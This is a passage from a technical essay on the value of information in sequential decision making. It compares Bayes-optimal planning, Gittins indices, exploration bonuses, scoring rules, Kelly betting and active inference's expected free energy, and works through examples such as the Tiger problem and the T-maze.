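The Tiger agent knows how accurate its hearing is, but many agents have to learn the rules of their environment while acting in it. The same method covers them if the agent treats the unknown rules as part of the hidden state. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sets out the standard version, the *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process* (Duff, 2002). Its states, called hyperstates, combine the agent's current situation s with its posterior φ over the rules:

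V(s, φ) = maxₐ [ r(s, φ, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, φ, a) V(s′, φ′) ].

Here r is the expected reward under the agent's current beliefs, and φ′ is the posterior after the agent observes the state the action led to. The best policy in this enlarged problem is the Bayes-optimal policy for the original one.

Suppose an agent has two pulls on two slot machines that pay 1 or nothing. One is known to pay 55% of the time. For the other, the agent considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, so it expects a payout half the time. Pulling the known machine twice is worth 1.10. If the agent tries the unknown machine first and wins, its estimate of the payout rate rises to two thirds, so it pulls that machine again. If it loses, it switches to the known machine. This plan is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.108, so the agent starts with the unknown machine even though its expected payout on the first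 pull is lower. If the agent had only one pull, it would choose the known machine.

If the unknown machine's rate were certain to be below 40%, the agent would never try it, however uncertain the exact rate was. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the general point that optimal exploration reduces only the uncertainty that matters for future returns. An agent that knew both rates would expect 1.30 from the two pulls. The Bayes-optimal agent expects less because it has to learn about the unknown machine by playing it.

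Engineers reached the same idea earlier. According to *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Feldbaum coined the term *dual control* in 1960–61 for a controller that takes into account future observations as well as past ones. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, describes its two jobs as directing a process towards its objective and probing it to improve later control.

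Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, study a case in which controlling well now conflicts with learning. The controller chooses an input u and observes u times an unknown number θ, plus noise. Its goal is to keep u close to θ. If its belief about θ has mean m, the best input for the present step is m. But when m is 0, that input multiplies θ by zero, and the controller observes only noise.

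The controller's expected loss at each step is (u − m)² + P, where m is the mean of its belief about θ and P is the variance. A controller that doesn't know θ expects to miss it, so P is part of the task loss, not a bonus for certainty. With noise of variance 1, an input u reduces P to P / (1 + u²P). Suppose m is 0, P is 3, and there is one more step, whose loss is weighted by half. An input of 0 leaves the variance at 3. An input of 0.61 adds 0.37 to the present loss but cuts the variance to 1.41, which reduces the next step's weighted loss by 0.79. Wang and colleagues computed the optimal policy over an unlimited number of steps for a simplified noise model. Under that policy, the input differs from m mainly when m is small and P is large, and it returns to m as the controller learns.

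Probing is not always useful. Corva cites a classic result by Bar-Shalom and Tse for linear systems with quadratic losses. If a controller's actions cannot affect how accurate its later estimates will be, the best it can do is act as if its current estimate were true.

### The Gittins index

For one family of problems, an agent can find the Bayes-optimal policy without planning over all its options together. In a *multi-armed bandit*, it repeatedly chooses among several "arms", such as slot machines or medical treatments, with unknown payout rates. John Gittins and David Jones proved in 1974 that each arm can be given a number, now called its *Gittins index*, such that always choosing the arm with the highest index is optimal. The index of an arm is

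G = max over stopping rules τ of E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] / E[ Σ γᵗ ],

where the sums run over the pulls made before the rule says stop, and rₜ is the reward from pull t. The theorem requires independent arms, one pull at a time, arms that do not change while the agent leaves them alone, and an unlimited future with a constant discount factor below 1.

*The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) explains the index as a comparison between an uncertain option and an equivalent certain one. For a slot machine with an unknown payout rate, the index is the known rate at which the agent would be indifferent between that machine and a second one. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) gives values for a discount factor of 0.99. An untried machine that could have any rate from 0 to 1 has a mean of 0.5 but an index of 0.870, so the agent would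 rather try it than pull a machine known to pay 86% of the time.

The index exceeds the mean because the agent can abandon the arm if it does badly. A rule that always stops after one pull gives the mean, so the index can't be lower. A rule that pulls again only after a win raises the ratio from 0.5 to 0.555, because the extra pull comes only when the arm looks good. Rules that allow more pulls raise it to 0.870. Villar and colleagues, following Gittins and Wang, call the excess over the mean the index's learning component.

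| Wins and losses so far | Mean | Gittins index | Learning component | Information gain from the next pull (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.870 | 0.370 | 0.193 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.784 | 0.284 | 0.110 |
| 3 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.695 | 0.195 | 0.059 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.5 | 0.650 | 0.150 | 0.040 |

The learning component comes entirely from reward, though it resembles an exploration bonus. It is worth about 1.9 units of reward per nat of information gain for the untried machine and 3.8 after ten pulls, so a bonus at a fixed rate per nat could not reproduce the index.

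The theorem no longer holds when only a limited number of pulls remain, but Villar and colleagues compute a similar index for that case. For the untried machine, it is 0.856 with 80 pulls left, 0.811 with 40 left and 0.5 with one left, when the result cannot improve any later choice.

They also simulated trials of 148 patients in which one treatment worked 30% of the time and the other 50%. On average, about 59 patients were cured when treatments were assigned at random, 68 when each patient got the treatment with the higher estimated success rate, and 70 when treatments were chosen using the Gittins index. Giving everyone the better treatment would have cured 74. But the trials that used the index showed a statistically significant difference only 36% of the time, compared with 81% under random assignment. An agent that explores only for reward stops testing a treatment once further tests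 no longer seem worthwhile, even if a scientist would want more evidence. Under some priors, it can settle permanently on the worse option.

### The double-counting argument

These results are the main argument against an epistemic term. The Bayes-optimal policy already accounts for all the reward that information can bring, so adding a bonus counts the same benefit twice.

The Bellman equation shows where the first count takes place. Let b̄ be the belief state the agent would reach after an action if it received no observation. The expected future value can then be split in two:

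Σ p(o | b, a) V(b′) = V(b̄) + [ Σ p(o | b, a) V(b′) − V(b̄) ].

The bracketed term is the decision value of the observation, including any improvement to later choices. Convexity ensures this term is never negative. For the second listen in the Tiger problem, with one more allowed, it is 3.06 − (−6.5) = 9.56. An agent that adds a bonus for the 0.145 nats of information counts the value of that information twice.

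Counting the value of information twice does not always change what the agent does. Suppose the unlimited Tiger planner also receives a bonus for each nat it gains by listening. If the bonus is below about 37 units of reward per nat, the planner still stops listening at a lead of three. Above that, it waits for a lead of four, and its expected reward from the task falls from 5.16 to 4.19. A small bonus is harmless here because listening again at a lead of three is clearly not worth the penalty. The same bonus could change the agent's choice in a problem where the options were closer in value.

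Wei points out that the bonus also gives an agent a reason to value ignorance, because an ignorant agent has more left to learn. Task reward is linear in the agent's beliefs, but information gain is *concave*, meaning that its graph bends downwards, and in the Tiger problem it peaks at even odds. This concavity works against the convexity that makes knowledge valuable to a planner that maximizes only reward.

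### Planners that cannot look far enough ahead

The usual reply is that real agents can't compute V. Planning 100 patients ahead with three treatments takes about 1.1 billion evaluations, according to Villar and colleagues' formula. The Gittins index needs fewer than 5,000, but only under the theorem's conditions. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) calls the optimal dual controller intractable in general and offers exploration bonuses as a computationally efficient alternative.

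Agents therefore simplify their planning, which often makes them undervalue information. In the Tiger problem, a planner that considers at most one more listen before opening a door listens once and then opens, for an expected reward of −7.5 instead of the optimal 5.16. It doesn't consider that if a second sound contradicted the first and left it with even odds, it could listen a third time.

An *open-loop* planner makes a more basic mistake. It compares fixed sequences of actions, such as "listen, listen, open the right-hand door", without letting later actions depend on what it hears. At even odds, that sequence is worth −47, compared with −45 for opening the right-hand door at once. Listening appears only to lower the value, so the agent opens a door immediately. Replanning after every action would not help, because the agent never listens in the first place.

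A *closed-loop* planner chooses among policies that specify what to do after each possible observation. The Bellman equation over belief states describes this kind of planning. Wei proves that closed-loop planning never has lower value than open-loop planning, since a closed-loop planner could always follow a fixed sequence of actions and ignore its observations.

Assuming too much future knowledge can be just as harmful. A shortcut called QMDP plans as if the agent will know the true state after its next action. Suppose the Tiger agent can also wait in silence for a penalty of 0.5. QMDP assumes the agent will know where the tiger is after either waiting or listening, so it values waiting at 9.5 and listening at 9, and the agent would wait forever.

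A bonus can correct such planners. If the Tiger agent that looks one listen ahead receives 50 units of reward per nat of information, it listens until it has heard the tiger on one side three more times than on the other, which is the optimal policy. The same bonus would make the unlimited planner listen too long. The right bonus therefore depends on how much of the value of information the planner already accounts for.

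But a bonus can also make a shallow planner's mistake worse. In an example from Scully and Terenin, an agent has found a prize of 10 and can pay 1 to open either of two more boxes before keeping the best prize. Box 1 contains 14 with probability one half, box 2 contains 18 with probability one fifth, and each is otherwise empty. Looking one box ahead, the agent prefers box 1, which is worth 11 compared with 10.6 for box 2. The best plan is to open box 2 first and open box 1 only if box 2 is empty. This plan is worth 11.4, compared with 11.3 for starting with box 1. Opening box 1 yields 0.693 nats of information and opening box 2 yields 0.500, so an information bonus strengthens the mistaken preference for box 1. The Gittins indices, 12 for box 1 and 13 for box 2, give the right order.

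The standard version of active inference plans open-loop. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2023) show in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* that it can match the reward-maximising policy when planning one step ahead but not, in general, further. Its epistemic term partly makes up for the missing value of future observations, and Wei derives a bound on how far the resulting agent can fall short. The correction is rough because, in the form Wei analyses, the planner doesn't update its beliefs between planned observations. It therefore credits three listens with 0.270 nats each, or 0.81 in total, although the agent has only 0.693 nats to gain.

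*Sophisticated inference*, a newer version of active inference, plans closed-loop. Da Costa and colleagues show that it can produce reward-maximising actions over any finite number of steps, in the limit where preferences for reward outweigh everything else. Outside that limit, it keeps the information term even though its planning already accounts for what the agent will learn. Wei points out that this extra term then makes its policy differ from the Bayes-optimal one.

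## Problems in which information gain is the right measure

An ideal planner needs no bonus for information, because its expected reward already includes the information's value. In some problems, though, expected reward rises by an amount equal or proportional to the information gain, so an agent can maximise reward by maximising information gain. Statisticians encountered these problems when studying how to choose experiments.

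### Choosing experiments

The blog post *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, named after a 1979 paper by the statistician José Bernardo, describes a scientist who wants to know how patients respond to different doses of a new diabetes drug. She can afford only a few tests. She writes a model with unknown parameters, such as the drug's maximum effect and the dose that produces half of it. She then calculates the expected information gain about those parameters for each set of doses she could test, and picks the set with the highest gain.

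This is the use Lindley had in mind for his measure. It assumes that the candidate experiments cost about the same and that the scientist trusts her model, since she calculates the gain from it. She must also decide what she wants information about. If she only wants to find the best dose but maximises information about every parameter, she may use her tests on doses that nobody would prescribe.

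An agent that maximises information gain still has to plan ahead. Suppose it wants to know whether two hidden coins match, and can make two observations. Looking at one coin provides no information about whether they match, but looking at both settles the question and gains 0.693 nats. The agent could also use one observation to get a hint that is right 60% of the time, which is worth 0.020 nats. If it maximised only the gain from its next observation, it would take the hint and no longer be able to look at both coins.

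Lindley measured uncertainty by entropy, but other measures are possible. Ginebra (2007) notes in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* that statisticians don't agree on what counts as a valid measure. In 1962 Morris DeGroot let the scientist choose her own function for the uncertainty of a belief, and defined the information in an experiment as the expected drop in that function. The expected drop is nonnegative for every experiment if and only if the function is concave.

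Entropy is one measure of uncertainty, and the value of perfect information is another. In the Tiger problem with one choice of door, perfect information is worth 55 at even odds and 16.5 after the agent hears one sound. The drop of 38.5 is the decision value of the first listen. Information gain is the expected drop in entropy, so it differs from decision value only in how it measures uncertainty. In a later review, *Changes in Utility as Information*, DeGroot argued that the distinction between measures that use an agent's utilities and those that use only its probabilities is less sharp than it seems.

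### Reporting a belief

Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, gave a reason for choosing entropy. A scientist usually lacks "a clear idea of the utility of his results", so Bernardo considered the decision of what to report, which any scientist could face. After seeing the result of an experiment, the scientist reports a probability distribution q over the possible answers and receives a score u(q, s), where s is the true answer.

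Bernardo required the score to be *strictly proper*, which means that she maximises her expected score only by reporting what she really believes. He also required it to be *local*, so that it depends only on the probability she gave to the true answer and ignores how she divided the rest among the false ones. The only smooth scores that meet both conditions have the form

u(q, s) = A ln q(s) + B(s),

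where A is a positive constant and B can be any function of the true answer.

Together, the two conditions lead to the logarithm. If the scientist believes p and reports q, her expected score under a local rule f is Σ p(s) f(q(s)), and the probabilities she reports must add up to 1. At the best report, she cannot gain by moving a little probability from one answer to another, so p(s) f′(q(s)) must be the same for every answer. If honesty is always best, this must be true at q = p for every belief she might hold. With three or more possible answers, it follows that x f′(x) is a constant A, so f(x) is A ln x plus a constant. With only two answers, the probability of one fixes the probability of the other, so every score is local and other proper scores remain possible.

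Now take the simplest case, u(q, s) = ln q(s). A scientist who believes p and reports q expects a score of

Σ p(s) ln q(s) = −H(p) − D(p ‖ q).

The divergence D is zero only when q equals p, so she reports p and expects −H(p). Without the experiment, she expects −H(prior). If she runs it and observes o, she expects −H(posterior after o). Therefore

rise in expected score = H(prior) − Σ p(o) H(posterior after o) = information gain.

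For other values of A, the rise is A times the information gain. B(s) does not affect the rise because her posterior averages to her prior, so the expected value of B is the same with or without the experiment.

Suppose the Tiger agent has to report a probability for each door instead of opening one, and its score is the natural log of the probability it gave to the tiger's actual location. At even odds it scores −0.693 wherever the tiger is. After one sound it reports 85% for the side it heard, which scores −0.163 if the sound was correct and −1.897 if not, or −0.423 on average. The first sound raises the expected score by 0.270. The second raises it by another 0.145, although it was worthless to an agent that then had to open a door, because the agent can adjust a report by any amount, as Ramsey's farmer could adjust his planting.

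The constant A also sets how much reward a nat of information is worth. As *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* points out, anyone who pays for a forecast with a scaled logarithmic score is setting the price of information. If the Tiger agent received 10 ln q(s) for its final report, a nat would be worth 10 units of reward. With a penalty of 1 per listen, the agent would stop listening once one side led by two reports, because the value of another listen would fall from 1.45 at a lead of one to 0.35 at a lead of two.

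All this assumes that nothing but the report is at stake. If a regulator will use the report to approve or reject a drug, some errors matter far more than others, and the logarithmic score does not account for the difference. Locality is also open to doubt. A forecaster who gave 20% to the true strength of a storm arguably deserves more credit if the other 80% went to similar strengths than if it went to "no storm at all". A score that gave this credit would not be local, so Bernardo's argument for entropy would not apply.

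### Kelly's gambler

Logarithmic scores also arise when a gambler reinvests winnings. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler who receives results over a private wire before they become public, sometimes with errors.

Suppose the bets are on a fair coin, a winning bet returns twice the stake, and the tip is right 85% of the time. The gambler divides all their capital between heads and tails, with a share a(s) on side s. If the coin lands on s, their capital is multiplied by 2a(s). They want capital to grow as fast as possible over many bets, so they maximise the average of ln 2a(s) = ln 2 + ln a(s). This is a logarithmic score plus a constant, with the shares replacing the reported probabilities. The gambler therefore does best by putting 85% on the side the tip favours and 15% on the other.

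The two bets partly cancel, so this is equivalent to staking 70% of the capital on the tip and holding back 30%. A correct tip multiplies the capital by 1.7 and a wrong one by 0.3. The growth rate is

0.85 ln 1.7 + 0.15 ln 0.3 = 0.270 nats per bet.

Without a tip, the gambler can do no better than keep their money, which gives a growth rate of zero. The tip therefore raises the growth rate by exactly its information gain.

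| Share of capital staked on the tip | Growth rate (nats per bet) | Long-run growth per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 40% | 0.209 | 23% |
| 70% | 0.270 | 31% |
| 90% | 0.200 | 22% |
| 100% | minus infinity | ruin |

Staking everything on every bet gives the highest expected capital, about 200 times the original sum after ten bets. But this average comes entirely from the 20% of cases in which all ten tips are right. In the other 80%, the gambler has nothing. Kelly showed that a gambler who stakes 70% each time will, with probability 1, eventually get and stay ahead of one who always stakes a different share.

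The odds don't have to be fair. Suppose a winning bet on the same coin returns 3 times the stake for heads and 1.5 times for tails. The gambler can now profit without a tip, at a growth rate of 0.059. With the tip, the rate is 0.329, so the tip still adds 0.270.

The equality fails if the bookmaker takes a cut. If a winning bet on either side returns 1.9 times the stake, the tip adds 0.235 nats per bet instead of 0.270. A tip that was right 52% of the time would add nothing, because a gambler who followed it would lose money on average.

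Information gain is also the wrong measure if the gambler can't reinvest. Kelly describes a man whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not his winnings. He should maximise his expected money, so he stakes the whole dollar on the tip and expects to win 70 cents. A second independent tip on the same toss wouldn't change that expectation. For a gambler who reinvests, the second tip raises the growth rate by 0.145 nats, because they would stake 94% of their money when the tips agreed and nothing when the tips conflicted.

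Kelly stressed that logarithms matter to his gambler because they add up over repeated bets, not because of how the gambler values money. For a gambler who bets only once, information gain is the right measure if their utility is the logarithm of their wealth.

In other markets, information gain is only an upper limit on what a tip can add to the growth rate, as Barron and Cover proved in *A Bound on the Financial Value of Information*. In one of their examples, an investor chooses between a stock that keeps its value and one that will fall to either half or three quarters of its price, with equal probability. Learning which fall is coming provides one bit of information, but it is worth nothing because the investor should avoid the second stock in either case.

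### Which measures of information match a decision

Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, call a measure of information *valid* if it equals the value of news in some decision problem. They prove that a measure is valid exactly when it has three properties: news that leaves beliefs unchanged contains no information, no news contains a negative amount, and the expected total from two observations doesn't depend on their order.

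The last condition rules out some measures that look reasonable, such as the distance between the old and new beliefs. Suppose the Tiger agent received a bonus equal to the size of the change in its probability for "left". If it learned the tiger's position immediately, that probability would move by 0.5. If it heard a sound first, the probability would move by 0.35, then by another 0.255 on average when it learned the position, for a total of 0.605. The agent would therefore get a larger bonus for learning the same thing in two steps. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average total is 0.693 nats either way.

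Frankel and Kamenica reach a similar result for people who sell information. If the buyer pays according to a valid measure, the seller never earns more by delaying information. Under any other payment rule that pays nothing for unchanged beliefs and never charges the seller, the seller can sometimes earn more by delaying.

Any concave measure of uncertainty that is zero at certainty is valid, because it corresponds to some decision problem. One example is *residual variance*, Σ p(s)(1 − p(s)). The amount by which an observation reduces residual variance is the observation's value to an agent whose reported probabilities are scored by the *Brier score*, a proper score based on squared errors.

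Valid measures can rank observations differently. Suppose the Tiger agent can either listen once or look under the left-hand door. If the tiger is there, the agent sees its tail 64% of the time, and otherwise it never sees a tail. Seeing the tail makes the agent certain that the tiger is on the left, while seeing nothing lowers the probability of that from 50% to 26%.

| Measure | Listening once | Looking under the left-hand door |
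|---|---|---|
| Information gain (nats) | 0.270 | 0.300 |
| Drop in residual variance | 0.245 | 0.235 |
| Decision value if the agent must open a door | 38.5 | 35.2 |
| Decision value if it can walk away for 0 | 0 | 3.2 |

Information gain favours looking, which is the better choice only if the agent can walk away. Frankel and Kamenica explain why by showing that, when there are two possible states, every decision problem is equivalent to a collection of simple choices between two actions, each with a cutoff probability at which the better action changes. Residual variance weights every cutoff equally, while entropy gives a cutoff r a weight of 1/(r(1 − r)), so a cutoff of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%.

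If the agent in the Tiger problem must open a door, its choice changes only when the probability that the tiger is behind the left door crosses 50%. If it can walk away, it opens a door only when it is at least 91% sure where the tiger is, so its choice changes at 9% and 91%. Hearing one sound never makes it that sure, but glimpsing the tail does.

A designer who doesn't know which decisions an agent will face therefore has a reason to use entropy if many of them are likely to require near-certainty. If they are more likely to depend on moderate probabilities, residual variance may be the better guide. Entropy can't exactly match ordinary decisions, because its weights add up to infinity. Frankel and Kamenica note that no decision problem with finite payoffs has entropy as its cost of uncertainty. The logarithmic score can have it because its penalty for assigning zero probability to the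 truth is infinite.

Entropy also adds up across independent questions, but residual variance doesn't. Two fair coins have a residual variance of 0.5 each but only 0.75 together. This favours entropy if the value of answering one question shouldn't depend on how many unrelated questions the agent is also asking.

### Knowledge as an end in itself

In *Conditionalization, cogency, and cognitive value* (1997), Oddie asks why someone who follows Bayes' rule should run an experiment that might upset beliefs they are content with. If someone wonders how old the universe is but will never act on the answer, Good's theorem gives them no reason to investigate. Skyrms allows that knowledge may be an end in itself as well as a means to better decisions.

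*Epistemic utility* is the value a set of beliefs has because of its accuracy, whatever the believer does with it. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, treats the epistemic value of gathering evidence separately from its pragmatic value. Measuring epistemic utility requires a way to score beliefs against the truth, usually a proper scoring rule.

Good's proof then works with beliefs in place of actions. After any observation, the agent could keep its prior, but under a strictly proper score it expects its posterior to be more accurate whenever the two differ. So free evidence never lowers its expected accuracy, and raises it whenever the evidence might change its beliefs.

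The agent's attitude to its own beliefs is stable only if the score is proper. Suppose an agent scored a belief by the probability it gave to the truth, instead of the logarithm of that probability. An agent that was 85% sure the tiger was on the left would expect to score 0.745 with its present belief, but 0.85 if it were certain the tiger was on the left. It would therefore prefer to become certain even if it had no further evidence.

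This argument supports an epistemic term, but not necessarily information gain. If accuracy is measured by the logarithmic score, the epistemic value of an observation is its information gain. If accuracy is measured by the Brier score, the epistemic value is the drop in residual variance, and the agent would listen for the tiger instead of looking for its tail.

A more serious objection is that not all truths are worth having. Learning a stranger's ten-digit phone number provides 23 nats of information if all digits are equally likely, while learning whether a promising cancer drug works provides at most 0.693 nats. An agent that valued accuracy about everything equally would prefer the phone number, and would need more than 30 equally uncertain drug trials to learn as much.

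Counting the time it takes to look up a phone number doesn't solve the problem, because the agent would compare uses of its time by the nats they provide and would go on to the next phone number. A better solution is to give each question a weight and value information about it in proportion. The agent then maximises a weighted sum of information gains and can ignore phone numbers. But the weights can't be derived from entropy. Someone has to choose them by deciding which questions matter, so they are a preference in the same way that rewards are.

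### Paying for useless information

People's behaviour does not necessarily show that information has value of its own. In *Bayesian Expected Uncertainty Reduction (B-EUR) Model*, Honda, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2026) asked participants to work out the shape of a hidden graph by choosing ten horizontal positions, one at a time, and seeing the graph's height at each. Participants received no reward for finding high points.

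In simulations, information gain was highest for moderately smooth graphs. If a graph is very jagged, each observation reveals little about neighbouring points, and if it is very smooth, a few observations reveal nearly everything. Participants' ratings of enjoyment and of the value of trying a point followed the same pattern. But learning the graph was their assigned task, as in Lindley's experiments, and they didn't have to give up anything else for it.

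In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2016), Bennett and colleagues tested whether people would pay to learn the result of a money lottery early. Paying didn't change their chances of winning, so the information had no decision value. Across two experiments, the 80 participants still paid considerable amounts for it. A model in which people dislike prolonged uncertainty explained their choices well.

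That explanation limits what we can infer from the result about other agents. If waiting in uncertainty is unpleasant, a person who pays to end it is buying relief, which belongs in extrinsic value along with their other preferences. An agent that doesn't mind waiting has no such reason to pay. The participants may also have been following a habit that serves people well in daily life, where information is often useful. Most people have the Allais preferences, which can lead them to pay to avoid information, so we can't infer what an agent ought to pay from what people pay alone.

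Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues (2021) show in *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility* that when an active inference agent has no preferences among outcomes, only the information term remains in its objective, so it chooses actions the way Lindley's scientist chooses experiments.

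## Active inference: both terms in one objective

Active inference agents choose plans by minimising expected free energy, a single quantity that covers both preferences and information. Supporters see this as an advantage over exploration bonuses, because the information term follows from the formula instead of being added to it. Researchers disagree, however, about whether the formula itself is justified.

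### Goals as preferred observations

A reward function gives each outcome a number. Active inference replaces it with a probability distribution p̃(o), which assigns high probability to the observations the agent wants. The tilde distinguishes this distribution from a forecast. A designer who starts from rewards r(o) can set

p̃(o) = exp(ψ r(o)) / Σ exp(ψ r(o)),

where the sum runs over all observations. Then ln p̃(o) is ψ r(o) plus a constant that is the same for every plan. The factor ψ is the preference precision, which fixes how much reward one nat is worth.

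Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) explain in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* that the agent supposes it has reached its goal and asks which actions it most probably took, rather than asking how to reach the goal.

The agent also needs a forecast of what it expects to happen under each plan. Let q(s | π) be its belief about the state that plan π will lead to, and p(o | s) the probability of each observation in that state. Their product, q(o, s | π), is the joint forecast of states and observations. Active inference papers usually call π a policy, but in the standard version it is a fixed sequence of actions.

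### The split into extrinsic and epistemic value

For one future time step, the expected free energy of a plan is

G(π) = E[ ln q(s | π) − ln p̃(o, s) ],

where E is the average over the forecast. The distribution p̃(o, s) combines what the agent wants with what it believes. It is the product of p̃(o) and the posterior p(s | o), so the agent wants certain observations and accepts whatever states go with them.

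The exact posterior is often too hard to compute, so the agent uses an approximation, q(s | o). This is the only approximate step in the split:

G(π) ≈ E[ ln q(s | π) − ln p̃(o) − ln q(s | o) ]

= −E[ ln p̃(o) ] − E[ ln q(s | o) − ln q(s | π) ]

= −E[ ln p̃(o) ] − Σ q(o | π) D(q(s | o) ‖ q(s | π)).

The average of ln p̃(o) is the extrinsic value. The remaining sum is the information gain, because q(s | π) is the agent's belief before the observation and q(s | o) is its belief afterwards. Both enter G with a minus sign, so an agent that minimises G seeks both preferred and informative observations. If q(s | o) is inaccurate, an exact calculation also adds the average divergence of q(s | o) from p(s | o), which raises G.

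Longer plans require another approximation. The standard version treats the time steps as independent and adds up the G calculated for each. This is why its estimate of the information gained from three listens in the Tiger problem exceeded the information available. A common rule then gives each plan a probability proportional to exp(−G).

### Risk, ambiguity and unknown parameters

The same quantity has a second form. Information gain is the entropy of the observation minus the entropy it would still have if the agent knew the state. The extrinsic term can also be split, because −E[ ln p̃(o) ] equals the entropy of the observation plus D(q(o | π) ‖ p̃(o)). When the two are combined, the entropy of the observation cancels, which leaves

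G(π) = D(q(o | π) ‖ p̃(o)) + Σ q(s | π) H[p(o | s)].

Active inference researchers call the divergence *risk* and the remaining sum *ambiguity*. Risk measures how far the forecast is from the preferred distribution, and ambiguity is the noise that would remain even if the agent knew the state. Both words have different meanings in economics.

An agent that is also unsure of its model's parameters θ subtracts a further term, the parameter information gain:

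E[ D(q(θ | o, s) ‖ q(θ | s)) ].

Designers have some choice over what to treat as a parameter. In a maze where food lies to the left or the right, Sajid and colleagues treat the food's location as a hidden state, while *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* treats it as a parameter. A sign that reveals the location provides 0.693 nats of information in both cases.

An agent without preferences chooses actions to maximise expected information gain, as Lindley's scientist does. If the information term is removed instead, the agent maximises expected utility. When an agent's preferences concern states instead of observations, removing ambiguity gives *KL control*, an engineering method for steering a system towards a desired distribution of states.

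Sajid and colleagues conclude that maximising expected utility is optimal only when the other terms in expected free energy vanish. They call minimising expected free energy "Bayes-optimal", but in decision theory that label refers to a policy whose objective has no separate information term.

### The T-maze

The standard demonstration uses a T-shaped maze. Friston and colleagues introduced it in their 2015 paper, and Sajid and colleagues ran it with three kinds of agent. A simulated mouse starts at the centre. Cheese is in either the left or the right arm, with equal probability, and a cue in the lower arm shows which. The mouse can make two moves, and it cannot leave the left or right arm once it has entered. Its log-preference is 6 for finding cheese, −6 for finding none, and 0 for everything else. The arms are slightly unreliable, and the correct one yields cheese 98% of the time.

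After converting these preferences to probabilities, the mouse's options for its first move have the following values in nats.

| First move | Extrinsic value | Information gain | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the centre | −6.70 | 0 | 6.70 | 0 | 6.70 |
| Visit the cue | −6.70 | 0.69 | 6.00 | 0 | 6.00 |
| Enter an arm | −6.70 | 0.60 | 6.00 | 0.10 | 6.10 |

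The extrinsic values are equal because the chances of finding cheese and finding none cancel out. The options differ only in how much information they provide, and the cue provides the most. Once the mouse has seen the cue, entering the correct arm has an expected free energy of 0.94, compared with 6.70 for staying where it is, so it goes to the cheese.

The mouse gets there only because it replans after its first move. At the start, the formula gives the best score to visiting the cue and staying there, because it treats the two steps as independent and counts the cue's 0.69 nats of information gain twice.

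Sajid and colleagues ran 50 trials. The agent that minimised expected free energy visited the cue and then took the cheese every time. The agent that maximised only information gain visited the cue, then stayed there or returned to the centre. The agent that maximised expected utility was as likely to wait at the centre as to visit the cue, and it could choose the correct arm reliably only after visiting the cue.

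Sajid and colleagues take this as evidence that agents maximising expected utility fail to use informative cues. But their agents chose among ten fixed sequences of moves, none of which was "visit the cue, then go where it points". Each of the ten has an expected utility of 0. A closed-loop planner could consider the missing plan, which is worth 0.98 × 6 − 0.02 × 6 = 5.76. It would therefore visit the cue without any information term. The simulation shows how the information term affects an open-loop planner.

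The agents also could not learn from one trial to the next. The cheese was in the same arm in 46 of the 50 trials. Going straight to the cheese scored 10 points, reaching it after visiting the cue scored 5, and choosing the wrong arm scored −10. An agent that always visited the cue would score about 250, and one that always went straight to the usual arm about 420. An agent that could learn would do better to skip the cue once it was more than 75% sure of the arm.

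*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* repeats the comparison in a version where the mouse can move only between neighbouring locations. Over 200 runs, agents with an information term always visited the cue and found the reward. Two planners without this term never visited the cue and found the reward about half the time.

The paper also introduces a harder problem, the Reactivity Maze. The goal is worth 1, a safe refuge is worth 0.33, and ending anywhere else loses reward. A cue identifies the goal, but leaving the cue takes the agent to a random position, so it must choose its next move according to where it lands.

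| Agent | Information term | What later actions can depend on | Runs with a cue visit | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational planner | Yes | Position | 100% | 1.00 |
| Sophisticated inference | Yes | All observations | 100% | 0.96 |
| Standard active inference | Yes | Nothing | 66% | 0.56 |
| Variational planner that assumes good luck | No | Position | 0% | 0.33 |
| Variational planner corrected for this | No | Position | 0% | 0.18 |

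The information term was not enough for the standard agent, because the agent scored fixed plans and so undervalued a cue it would have to react to. The planners without the term were similarly limited, because their planned actions could depend on position but not on what the cue had revealed about the goal. Visiting the cue led to the full reward of 1 in every run of the best agent, so a planner that maximised reward over belief states would visit it too.

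In a third test, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only the nine squares around it. The variational planner succeeded in 89% of runs with or without the information term, but took about 31 steps with it and 27 without. The agent came across the key and door while moving around, so it had no separate cue to seek out.

### Whether free-energy minimisation requires exploration

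Active inference grew out of the *free energy principle*, which holds that living things persist by keeping their observations unsurprising. The surprise of an observation is −ln p(o). It is hard to compute, so the agent minimises the *variational free energy* of its belief q(s) instead:

F = E[ ln q(s) − ln p(o, s) ] = D(q(s) ‖ p(s | o)) − ln p(o),

where the average is over q(s). Because the divergence is never negative, F is never smaller than the surprise. Minimising F improves the agent's belief, and an agent that can act can also lower F by making its observations less surprising.

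The usual argument for expected free energy extends this to the future. An agent that minimises free energy must expect to keep doing so. It does not know its future observations, so it averages over them and chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy.

Millidge and colleagues object that G is not the free energy of a future observation. F uses the belief the agent holds after observing, while G uses the belief it holds before. If the later belief is kept, the result is what they call the *free energy of the future*:

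FEF(π) = E[ ln q(s | o) − ln p̃(o, s) ].

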